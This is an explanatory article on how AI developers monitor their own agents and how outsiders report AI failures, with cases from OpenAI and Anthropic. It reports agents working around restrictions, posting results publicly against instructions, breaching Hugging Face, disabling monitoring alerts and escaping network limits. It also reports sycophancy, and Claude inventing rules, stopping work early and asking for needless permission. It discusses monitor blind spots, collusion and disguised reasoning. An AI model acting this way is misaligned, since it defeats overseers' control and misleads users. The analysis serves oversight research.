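# Self-monitoring by AI developers and independent reporting of AI failures

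## Who can see what an AI agent did, and who has a reason to report it

Self-monitoring by AI developers means that a company uses its own staff and software to review records of what its AI systems did and look for failures. Independent reporting comes from anyone else who notices a failure and makes it public, including users, victims, journalists, researchers, evaluators and officials. The balance between the two has shifted because developers now use their newest systems for their own work before releasing them, and some are never released. Until a system is released, only the company has a full record of what went wrong, and it decides how much to tell the public.

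Most of the failures at issue involve AI agents. An agent is a system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, running code or sending messages, and using the results to choose its next step. The software around it stores a record of each run, called a log or transcript. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), a full log holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, any web pages or files the agent read, its answers and actions, and the times and identifiers that link these together. Where the company keeps it, the log also holds the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. Reading that text can be the quickest way to find the cause of a failure. In one OpenAI evaluation that Ezell and colleagues cite, an agent's chain of thought plainly showed its plan to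 cheat by skipping software tests. They add that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, so it cannot establish the cause by itself.

Logs also differ in what they capture. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and compared logging tools on criteria including whether they record the inputs and results of each step, messages between agents, reasoning, and permissions. A log that omits permissions can show that an agent deleted a file without showing whether anyone had allowed it to. Wang and colleagues conclude that even detailed logs may not provide sufficient evidence. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events but does not specify a session log for agents, which leaves much of the choice to whoever builds the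 system. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and some approved customers could arrange for no storage at all, so there may be no record left to check when a complaint arrives in the third month.

Staff cannot read every run, so developers use monitors, which are AI models that read agents' logs and flag suspicious behaviour for human review. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows a whole run, because steps that each look harmless can add up to something nobody would have approved.

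### Why internal use produces no complaints

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. The paper distinguishes this from development because the system is already doing useful work. Staff versions often have fewer restrictions than the versions on sale, and they may have permissions that no customer's chatbot has, such as write access to experimental code or the ability to start a training run for another model.

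Once a product is on the market, outsiders can learn how it behaves whether or not its maker wants them to. Users post strange answers, academics test it, rivals compare it with their own products, and reporters write about all of this. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment generates none of these signals, and that information leaves the company only when the company chooses to release it. Employees also use the system, but they complain to a manager rather than in public.

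"None" may be slightly too strong. In July 2026 OpenAI described a long-running model that had taken unwanted actions during limited internal use that its earlier tests had not captured. The company paused access, added safeguards, restored limited access, and told the public several weeks after that. In one of the failures, the model had instructions to post some results only to an internal channel, but it also submitted them to a public code repository, where outsiders picked up the method and built on it. The outsiders could see the submission, but they would have needed the instruction, which was in OpenAI's log, to recognise it as a failure.

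### Detection and disclosure

Before the public learns of a failure, someone must notice it (detection) and someone must tell people outside the company (disclosure). The disclosure lag is the time between the failure and its first public report. On 11 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) five days later without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI identified its own models as responsible on 21 July.

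One part of a company can detect a failure while the people with authority to act on it or publish it remain unaware of it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had seen early signs of the behaviour in late May, but that the significance of those signs was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July.

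Detecting failures and getting them reported therefore require different remedies. A better monitor makes detection more likely but doesn't make a company more willing to report what it finds, and a stronger incentive to report doesn't help someone who cannot see the failure.

### What each party sees, gains and risks

| Party | What it can see | What it gains by reporting | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
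| Developer | Everything it chose to record and keep | Credit for candour, legal compliance, the first word | Lawsuits, lost sales, exposure of trade secrets |
| Employee | The records that the job opens | A repair that management had put off | Career |
| User | Own requests and the answers to them | A fix, a warning to others | Some time, perhaps some privacy |
| Victim | Traces on its own systems | Help from police, a case for compensation | Admission of its own weak security |
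| Journalist | What sources and documents show | Readers, professional standing | Errors, libel claims, loss of sources |
| Researcher | Released models; others by permission | Publication | Future access |
| Paid evaluator | Whatever the agreement opens | A reputation for rigour | The next agreement |
| Government | What the law lets it demand | Public safety, a mandate fulfilled | Leaks of secrets, conflict with industry |

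Developers see the most of what an agent did, but they also have the most mixed motives for reporting it. Ezell and colleagues write that developers have "poor incentives to share some of their findings externally". Publishing a failure raises questions about liability, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted of the July attack. It can also reveal methods that cost a great deal to develop, and Kwon and Casper accept that such secrets deserve protection. Reporting a weakness before it is fixed may also help attackers.

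Developers still disclose failures. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that it was publishing preliminary findings early to help defenders and to show what models could now do. The victim had already published about the incident and gone to the police, so staying silent would have been hard. Both explanations may well be true. A company that speaks first can also describe the failure in its own words and announce the fix at the same time. Some reporting is also required by law. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Both shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports go to state officials, so a developer can meet its deadline without telling the public.

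Reporting looks less worthwhile for employees. SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, but Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act. They note that even a protected whistleblower has to recognise the problem, understand that it matters to a regulator, and accept damage to their career.

Users are valuable reporters mainly because they risk almost nothing by reporting a failure. However, they see only a small part of what an agent does, and their complaints often go only to the developer. OpenAI, for instance, lets users attach a conversation's identifier to a complaint so that its staff can find the log. This helps the company detect the failure but doesn't inform anyone else.

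Victims have a stronger motive to report, particularly when they have customers of their own to warn, but they too see only part of what happened. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack on it from more than 17,000 recorded events and still could not tell which model had carried it out. Outside researchers also lack information. In 2025 they reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that allowed a malicious email with hidden instructions to make it reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the public notices omitted the information that would show why the agent complied. Researchers cannot even find such flaws in unreleased models. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, estimates that public models will probably trail the best internal ones by three to six months.

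Journalists depend on all the parties above for information. They benefit from publishing stories that a company would rather keep quiet, and they can keep asking questions. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president dodged questions about the July attack at a press event while the investigation continued. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* relayed a Wall Street Journal account of how long the victim had waited for an answer. But a reporter without an inside source has no way to learn that there is something to ask about.

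At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence objected to a standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". An outside evaluator with access to logs can check the grading, but the developer controls that access. Evaluators can therefore depend on developers even when they aren't paid by them. METR, which assesses risks from advanced AI, takes no payment for its risk assessments, but developers have given it access and free model usage, according to METR's *Featured Research*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that the need for good working relationships with companies affected how it designed the exercise, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim when the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly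 relevant. METR's openness about this is creditable, but the influence is still a drawback of the arrangement.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine the independence of the result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) collects remedies, including pooled funding for audits, rotation of auditors from a regulator-managed list, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

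Governments could in principle see more than any evaluator because they can compel disclosure. For internal systems, however, Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which officials need to know that a system exists, and roughly what it can do, before they can use their power to demand information about it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how detection and disclosure combine. All the figures in it are illustrative; nobody has measured them. Let *d* be the chance that a party detects a given failure and *r* the chance that it reports what it has detected. If the parties act independently, the public learns of the failure with probability

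1 − (1 − *d*₁*r*₁)(1 − *d*₂*r*₂)(1 − *d*₃*r*₃)…

Suppose the developer detects the failure with probability 0.9 and, having detected it, discloses it with probability 0.3. If no one else reports the failure, the public learns of it with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Perfect monitoring would raise that only to 0.30.

If there are also 200 users, each with a 0.02 chance of noticing the failure and a 0.5 chance of reporting it if they do, then each user has only a 0.01 chance of reporting it publicly. The chance that all 200 stay silent is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. The developer stays silent with probability 0.73, so the chance that nobody reports the failure is about 0.13 × 0.73, or roughly 0.10. The public therefore has about a 0.90 chance of learning of it.

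Internal deployment removes the users. If one outside reviewer with access to the logs replaces them, detecting the failure with probability 0.8 and reporting a detected failure with probability 0.7, the probability that someone reports it is 1 − 0.73 × 0.44, or about 0.68. It would take 82 users to match this reviewer. If the developer can block half of the reviewer's reports, the probability drops to about 0.47, and 33 users would match the reviewer.

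The 0.90 figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence, but many failures are visible either to every user or to none. If half of all failures are invisible to every user, and each user notices each of the others with probability 0.04, the average stays at 0.02 but the public's chance of learning falls to about 0.63. That is lower than the chance with the single unblocked reviewer. The blocking figure is probably too optimistic as well, because a developer able to block half would be unlikely to choose that half at random.

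Reports can also be false. If each user had a one-in-a-thousand chance per month of reporting a failure that never happened, and a real failure occurred in one month out of ten, only about a third of the months with a user report would contain a real failure. Someone with the log could usually tell which months those were. Outsiders without it would have to trust the developer or the user.

The fixed 0.3 is perhaps the least realistic number, because a developer's willingness to disclose a failure depends on whether someone else might disclose it first. Let *c* be the net harm to the company from disclosing the failure, *k* the harm if another party exposes it, and *q* the chance of that exposure. A company that weighs only these will disclose when *c* is less than *qk*. With the 200 independent users *q* is about 0.87, with the reviewer 0.56, and with the half-blocked reviewer 0.28. If exposure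 does twice as much harm as disclosure, the company discloses in the first two situations but not in the third. Blocking half of the reviewer's reports then lowers the public's chance of learning about the failure from about 0.96 to 0.28, because the developer also stops disclosing. With the fixed 0.3, the fall was only from 0.68 to 0.47. With no outside observer *q* is zero, and the company discloses only if *c* is negative, meaning that legal penalties, conscience or the credit for candour already make disclosure the better choice.

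## OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of how it monitors the coding agents its employees use to write and run software inside the company. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), these agents can reach some internal systems, read the documentation and code behind the company's safeguards and, in some cases, try to alter those safeguards. Self-monitoring should be at least as likely to work here as anywhere else, because OpenAI controls the agents, the systems they work on and the logs.

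### From a finished session to a human reviewer

The monitor was another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's most powerful. After an agent finished a session, the monitor read the full log, including the chain of thought. It looked for behaviour that conflicted with what the employee wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules. It gave each suspicious case a category and a severity level and alerted staff. Tarre names two teams that reviewed the escalated cases: Safety Oversight, and Security Incident Response and Investigation. People saw only the conversations that looked problematic. OpenAI defended this as a way to limit how much of its employees' work other humans read.

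The monitor did all this within 30 minutes of the end of a session. That is fast for an audit, but a review that happens after the agent has acted cannot block the action. Researchers call this offline monitoring. If an agent did something harmful in the first minute of a six-hour session, the monitor might not review it until almost six and a half hours later. OpenAI hoped to shorten the delay and eventually to check some actions before agents took them.

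Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs. OpenAI said it covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Most of the rest came from custom or local setups, which OpenAI was still working to include. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserved for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims.

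A company would want such a system because it leaves staff far less to read. Even if "tens of millions" meant only ten million, staff would have had about 67,000 runs a day to read, whereas 1,000 alerts over five months is about seven a day. Somewhere between one run in 10,000 and one in 100,000 produced a moderate alert. This isn't the rate of misbehaviour, because many of the alerts came from employees who deliberately provoked the agents to test them, and the count leaves out whatever the monitor missed.

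In most of the cases the monitor found, agents were too eager to finish the job and tried to get around restrictions, particularly when the wording of a request nudged them that way. In one case, an agent that was denied access tried several workarounds before settling on an approach the rules allowed. OpenAI concluded that its own standing instructions had encouraged this, and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop. An outsider who had seen only the agent's actions could hardly have suggested this fix, because only OpenAI and its agents could read the instructions.

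OpenAI also said that it had seen no evidence that its agents had motivations beyond the original task. A reader objected online that some of the published examples didn't fit this claim, and suggested that OpenAI meant only that the agents did not seem to care what happened after the session ended. An OpenAI researcher who had worked on the monitor agreed that the agents' goals seemed short-sighted in this sense and that OpenAI's sentence could have been phrased better.

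### What zero serious alerts can show

The absence of any top-level alert in five months is the most reassuring result in the March account, but how reassuring it is depends on the probability *s* that the monitor recognises a serious case, which OpenAI could not supply. If *k* serious cases occurred and the monitor's misses are independent, it misses all of them with probability (1 − *s*)*ᵏ*. For three serious cases, that probability is one in a thousand when *s* is 0.9 and about one in three when *s* is 0.3. At the lower value, five months without a top-level alert would be weak evidence that no serious case had occurred.

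Tarre reports that OpenAI acknowledged it could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor missed misbehaviour in open-ended real work, and said that doing so would take more targeted tests. The latest monitor scored perfectly in a staged exercise in which an agent tries to sabotage changes to code, though OpenAI noted that the exercise was in several respects easier for the monitor than real deployments.

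OpenAI's second piece of evidence came from real traffic. The monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported through internal channels, as well as cases that nobody had reported. The comparison is sensible because these employees were present when the agent misbehaved. However, *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a fellowship study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that the result shows little if employees catch only the obvious cases.

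The objection is stronger than it may look, because a monitor could catch every case that employees report and still miss most misbehaviour. At a hypothetical company, agents misbehave 1,000 times, 100 times obviously and 900 times subtly. Employees report half of the obvious cases and none of the subtle ones. The monitor flags all of the obvious cases and 30% of the subtle ones, 370 in all. The company could truthfully announce that its monitor caught all 50 cases employees reported and found 320 more, even though the monitor missed 63% of the misbehaviour.

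The strength of OpenAI's comparison also depends on the number of employee reports. A monitor that misses one in ten obvious cases would still catch all five of five reported cases about 59% of the time. If there were enough reports, the comparison rules out a monitor that cannot detect blatant misconduct, but very little else.

### GovAI's five recommendations

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the sort of harmful action that a misaligned agent might take. Because the developer already knows these transcripts contain harmful actions, it can see which ones the monitor fails to flag. As far as GovAI knew, no other developer had published anything about its offline monitoring.

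Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the synthetic attacks but, according to GovAI, not how many of those attacks reach a human. Later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it, so people may see few of the attacks even when the published flagging rate is high.

GovAI recommends that developers do the following:

1. Report what fraction of model outputs they monitor, separately for each type of deployment.
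2. Report what fraction of synthetic attacks the system sends to human review.
3. Report what fraction of those the reviewers then escalate.
4. Report how much time passes between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, since otherwise the second and third figures tell outsiders little.

The chance that a real attack leads to any response is the product of the first three figures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a monitor flags 95% of synthetic attacks, but later filters keep only 60% of what it flags. Then 57% reach a person. If reviewers escalate 80% of these, and the company monitors 90% of its traffic, the chance of a response is 0.9 × 0.57 × 0.8, or about 0.41. A company that published only its monitor's flagging rate would publish 95%. In the previous section's worked example, the developer had a 0.9 chance of detecting a failure, which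 is more than twice the chance of a response here.

A defender of the company might say that even the 0.41 is unreliable, which is the reason for the fifth recommendation.

Staff can construct only the attacks that they can imagine, and a capable agent might try something else.

Publishing such figures could also carry a risk. One reader of the March account worried that future models would learn from it how closely OpenAI watches them. The OpenAI researcher replied that other laboratories seemed to be doing worse on the resources, coverage and capability of their monitoring, and that making monitoring an industry norm mattered more. Accepting the risk is reasonable for coverage rates and delays, which would be of little use to an agent trying to escape notice, but less reasonable for a description of the particular behaviour that a monitor misses.

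### A model that checks its own kind

Readers also questioned the use of GPT-5.4 to check agents built on similar models, asking why a scheming model would report a copy of itself. The researcher accepted the concern and said that OpenAI needed to watch for collusion and measure it. But the researcher argued that the strongest available models made the best monitors for the time being, partly because the main fault OpenAI saw was an obsession with completing the task or appearing to complete it. OpenAI also had several monitors read each run, some of them older models.

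The argument fits the evidence of March 2026. An agent that cuts corners to finish its work has no evident reason to protect another agent, and a monitor with the same fault would still have the task of finding misconduct. But the argument covers only the faults OpenAI had already found, and collusion would by its nature be hard to find. The extra monitors help only to the extent that they miss different cases. Two monitors that each miss 20% of cases would together miss 4% if their misses were independent, but 20% if they missed the same cases. Another reader pointed out that small, cheap models are often distilled from large ones (trained on their output), so they may inherit the large models' faults.

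When someone asked how OpenAI tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it, the researcher replied that an agent would first have to think of such an attack. The monitor should see that planning, the researcher said, because OpenAI's models wrote down their reasoning and seemed unable to control what they wrote. The researcher added that deliberately attacking the monitor and, as a test, training models to disguise their reasoning were high priorities.

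This reply depends on a property of the models that may not last. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) examined two indicators: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how far it can control the reasoning it does write. They found that stronger base models and some architecture changes improve unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, can increase control over written reasoning, as can training on text produced by other models. They call both indicators imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable.

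In October, Ghaffary (2026) reported a more direct problem in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*. OpenAI had disclosed that its agents weakened an internal monitoring system and switched off some of its alerts during two coding tasks. The company was still assessing whether its models had a wider tendency to avoid monitoring, and said that it didn't "yet have a satisfying explanation". Two tasks are too few to establish a tendency, but they show that when agents work on a developer's own code, the developer cannot assume that the monitor is out of their reach.

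### Training and evaluation runs

The 99.9% in the March account was a share of internal coding traffic, which was only part of what OpenAI's agents did inside the company. The trouble that summer began outside that traffic. In its technical report on the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI traced the earlier misconduct to training runs in May and the break-in itself to cybersecurity evaluations, for which it had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

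OpenAI's descriptions of its earlier monitoring differ slightly. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says monitoring concentrated on internal deployments and on reinforcement learning runs for frontier models, but did not cover all training and other runs that used tools. The technical report says it focused on internal coding "rather than research workloads". It is therefore unclear how much training OpenAI monitored before the summer. The technical report is clearer about the evaluations behind the July attack, because it discusses what the present monitor would have caught if it had been running.

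OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, where capable models had access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. This priority was defensible, but it treated evaluations as safer than actual work, even though the agents being evaluated also had tools and a shared internal service to exploit. GovAI's request for coverage figures by type of deployment is aimed at this gap, because outsiders could learn nothing about the monitoring of evaluations from a single percentage for coding, however accurate.

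### What OpenAI has added since

OpenAI made the first change before the July attack was public. It built a monitor for the long-running model whose unwanted actions had led the company to suspend internal access. The monitor could pause a session while the agent was still working and ask the user to review it. When OpenAI recreated some of the settings in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It cautioned that an agent in such a replay does not always repeat what it did the first time.

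In August OpenAI extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July attack. It also extended monitoring to all other tool use by Astra, a stronger model still in development. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. That is a substantial amount, and it gives a company under commercial pressure a continuing reason to monitor less.

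The August rules also changed what happens after an alert. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In late June, according to OpenAI, staff had traced a security alert to an evaluation and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue probably matters as much as any improvement in the monitor, because alerts only help if people act on them.

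OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes four automated layers followed by a human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains how they fit together. The first layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity instead of its text. OpenAI sets them to raise too many alarms rather than too few, and sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. That sample would probably miss a single failure, but if the probes overlooked the same kind of failure 50 times, it would have about a 92% chance of including at least one instance.

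The second layer is a model that reads recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for signs of deception, unauthorised actions or attempts to manipulate an evaluation. Frontier reinforcement learning and internal coding traffic goes directly to this model, without passing through the probes. It checks this traffic at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which would remove the long wait in the March design. Suspicious cases go to an investigative agent that can read all the available transcripts of a run, look up what an evaluation was for and run code in isolation to test the evidence. One set of these agents looks for security incidents that may need someone to intervene, and another examines alignment.

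OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the records of the July attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the test rather favored the system because its designers knew what had gone wrong. An incident in September was a better test. A model in training got past its network restrictions and reached the live internet, and the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes. A human responder began to review the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. However, this is only one success, which OpenAI chose to publish.

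### Every run, within minutes

No outside reporter could have matched those 18 minutes. The model was in training, so it had no users, and an outsider who noticed its traffic could not have known that it was forbidden. Only the developer can read every run in full while there is still time to stop it. The developer can also search past runs for the pattern of behaviour that led to a break-in, which a victim has no way to discover. After July, OpenAI searched millions of past runs for behaviour it had not known to look for at the time, and found that some forms of cheating had become more common as training went on.

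These advantages depend on the monitor covering the run. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reported on 22 October that an outside test had found gaps, which OpenAI says it has patched and METR has not rechecked. METR also estimated that, for agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, the system was set up to cover only about 75% to 94% of internal traffic. This estimate doesn't refute the 99.9% figure from March, which covered only coding and an earlier period, but it is much lower and covers the models that matter most.

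Even with better monitoring, OpenAI still chooses what to publish. On 16 September the company released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary. The reports describe what went wrong in those six cases but don't show how many other cases the monitors found.

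## Two faults that users reported in 2025: ChatGPT's flattery and Claude's worse answers

Twice in 2025, users publicised a fault that the developer had missed in its own tests or given too little weight. OpenAI and Anthropic each then published a post-mortem, an account of what had gone wrong, so readers can compare what users noticed with what staff knew at the time.

### ChatGPT's flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged rash decisions.

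According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated evaluations before the launch generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a company gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no launch evaluation tracked sycophancy. Some experienced staff who talked to the model felt that it was slightly off. OpenAI chose the test results over their impression and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

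OpenAI's description suggests why the figures were misleading. In training, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test then relied partly on the same kind of rating, so it was unlikely to reveal that bias. The journalist Kelsey Piper guessed something similar at the time. Piper thought that flattering answers probably won side-by-side comparisons but that users hated flattery once it was everywhere (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*). If that is right, users' ratings helped to cause the fault that users later exposed in their posts.

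The posts were easy to share, and anyone could see what was wrong without a log or technical knowledge. One screenshot showed ChatGPT encouraging a person who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet". VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* described another, in which ChatGPT called a joke business idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly acknowledged the problem. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025) reports that he agreed on 25 April with a user who found the model "very yes-man like lately" and promised changes on 27 April. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. It began restoring an older version on 28 April, and Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*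 reported that all users had it by late on 29 April, five days after the rollout of the flattering version began.

The number of ChatGPT users helps to explain the speed. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so if one in a million had posted a complaint, there would have been 500 complaints. Users don't deserve all the credit, because OpenAI was also watching its own usage data that weekend. But the company had favourable data before the launch too, and it changed its mind only after the public complaints.

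A later New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Three of them said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. OpenAI's post-mortem left this out and said that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the channel was not part of the formal review, but a reader of the post-mortem alone would probably conclude that nobody had raised the problem before the launch.

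### Claude's worse answers

Anthropic's fault was much harder to see. In early August 2025 some users began to complain that its model Claude was giving worse answers, but at first the company could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. By late August the complaints were so frequent and persistent that Anthropic opened an investigation. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced them to three bugs in the systems that run the model.

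| Bug | What went wrong | Start | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Some requests went to servers meant for very long inputs | 5 August | From 4 September; complete on Anthropic's own platform by 16 September |
| Corrupted output | Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code | 25 August | 2 September |
| Faulty word selection | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next word | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

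Misrouting initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's main models. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made misrouting more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected much more than others, because their follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Misrouting was rare for customers who reached Claude through Amazon or Google, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

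Anthropic gave several reasons why its evaluations had missed the problem. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a long task can still succeed. The evaluations were also noisy. Consider a hypothetical benchmark of 500 questions, of which a healthy model answers 80% correctly and a misrouted request is half as likely to get a correct answer. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the score would fall by about 0.3 percentage points, whereas chance alone typically moves such a score by 1.8. With 16% misrouted, it would fall by 6.4 points, which staff could notice, but only if they ran the benchmark on the servers that customers were using. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on those servers.

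Anthropic's privacy controls also slowed the diagnosis. They limit how and when engineers can read conversations with Claude, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers could not simply examine the bad answers and work backwards. A complaint sent through the product can therefore both alert engineers to a problem and give them access to a conversation they might otherwise be unable to read. The company said it would build tools to investigate complaints without sacrificing privacy.

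Users' descriptions helped to isolate the bugs. After Anthropic found the word-selection bug in Haiku 3.5, for example, it noticed that complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern, and it reversed the change there too. But the complaints were also confusing, because three bugs were producing different symptoms on different platforms and many users had no trouble at all. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change, which looked harmless.

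Anthropic published its explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the first bug appeared. Users had made the symptoms public within days.

### A repeat in Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), published on 23 April, again traced a month of complaints to three changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning Claude Code did before answering, because long waits made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April, after users said they preferred better answers. A change on 26 March was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its actions. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April. On 16 April it instructed Claude to keep its messages short, which made Claude's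 programming worse, and it withdrew the instruction four days later.

Anthropic's staff used Claude Code themselves, but neither their use nor the company's evaluations reproduced the faults at first. Many employees ran a different version from the public one. An internal experiment made the memory bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The short-message instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop only when Anthropic ran a broader set. The company said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples ultimately allowed it to find and fix the problems, and it promised that more of its staff would use the public version.

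Stella Laurenzo, a Claude customer and an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of more than 6,800 coding sessions, which TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* summarised. She found that cases of Claude giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for needless permission had risen from none in early March to about ten a day. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, writing on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, thanked her but disputed part of the analysis. He said one change had hidden Claude's reasoning from the screen without altering the reasoning itself. Laurenzo could document a decline in detail from her records, but she couldn't tell from them what had happened on Anthropic's side.

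### The limits of user reports

Without that information, users tend to guess at causes, and often at motives. In 2025 Anthropic felt it necessary to state that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. In the 2026 episode, Anthropic's own tests had shown that the lower reasoning setting made Claude slightly less intelligent, and the company had accepted this in exchange for speed. A user who suspected that Anthropic had knowingly made Claude Code worse was therefore partly right, although the company had announced the change inside the product.

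The suspicion returned in November 2026, when several users accused Claude of sabotaging their work, especially AI research. РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* reports that one startup founder published log fragments as evidence. Another, Drew Breunig, objected that questioning Claude about what it did proves nothing, because it nearly always apologises after a failed session, even if its decision was correct. Anthropic denied training Claude to sabotage anyone and blamed excessive caution, saying that in long tasks Claude sometimes invents rules for itself and then follows them too strictly.

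Anthropic's internal tests supported users' complaint that Claude was leaving work unfinished, whatever the cause. According to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian account of the dispute, the new model Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63% of moderately complex sessions on open-ended research tasks. Users could not have produced such a figure, because they know only how often Claude failed in their own sessions.

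According to the same account, Anthropic deliberately applied hidden limits to some requests about building advanced language models for the first two days after it launched its model Fable 5 in June 2026. Users received no warning, so they would have struggled to tell a restricted answer from an ordinary poor one. Anthropic estimated that the limits affected about 0.03% of traffic. It dropped them on 10 June and later called them a mistake. Users would find it even harder to catch an agent that deliberately concealed its own misconduct, because they would have no bad answer to complain about.

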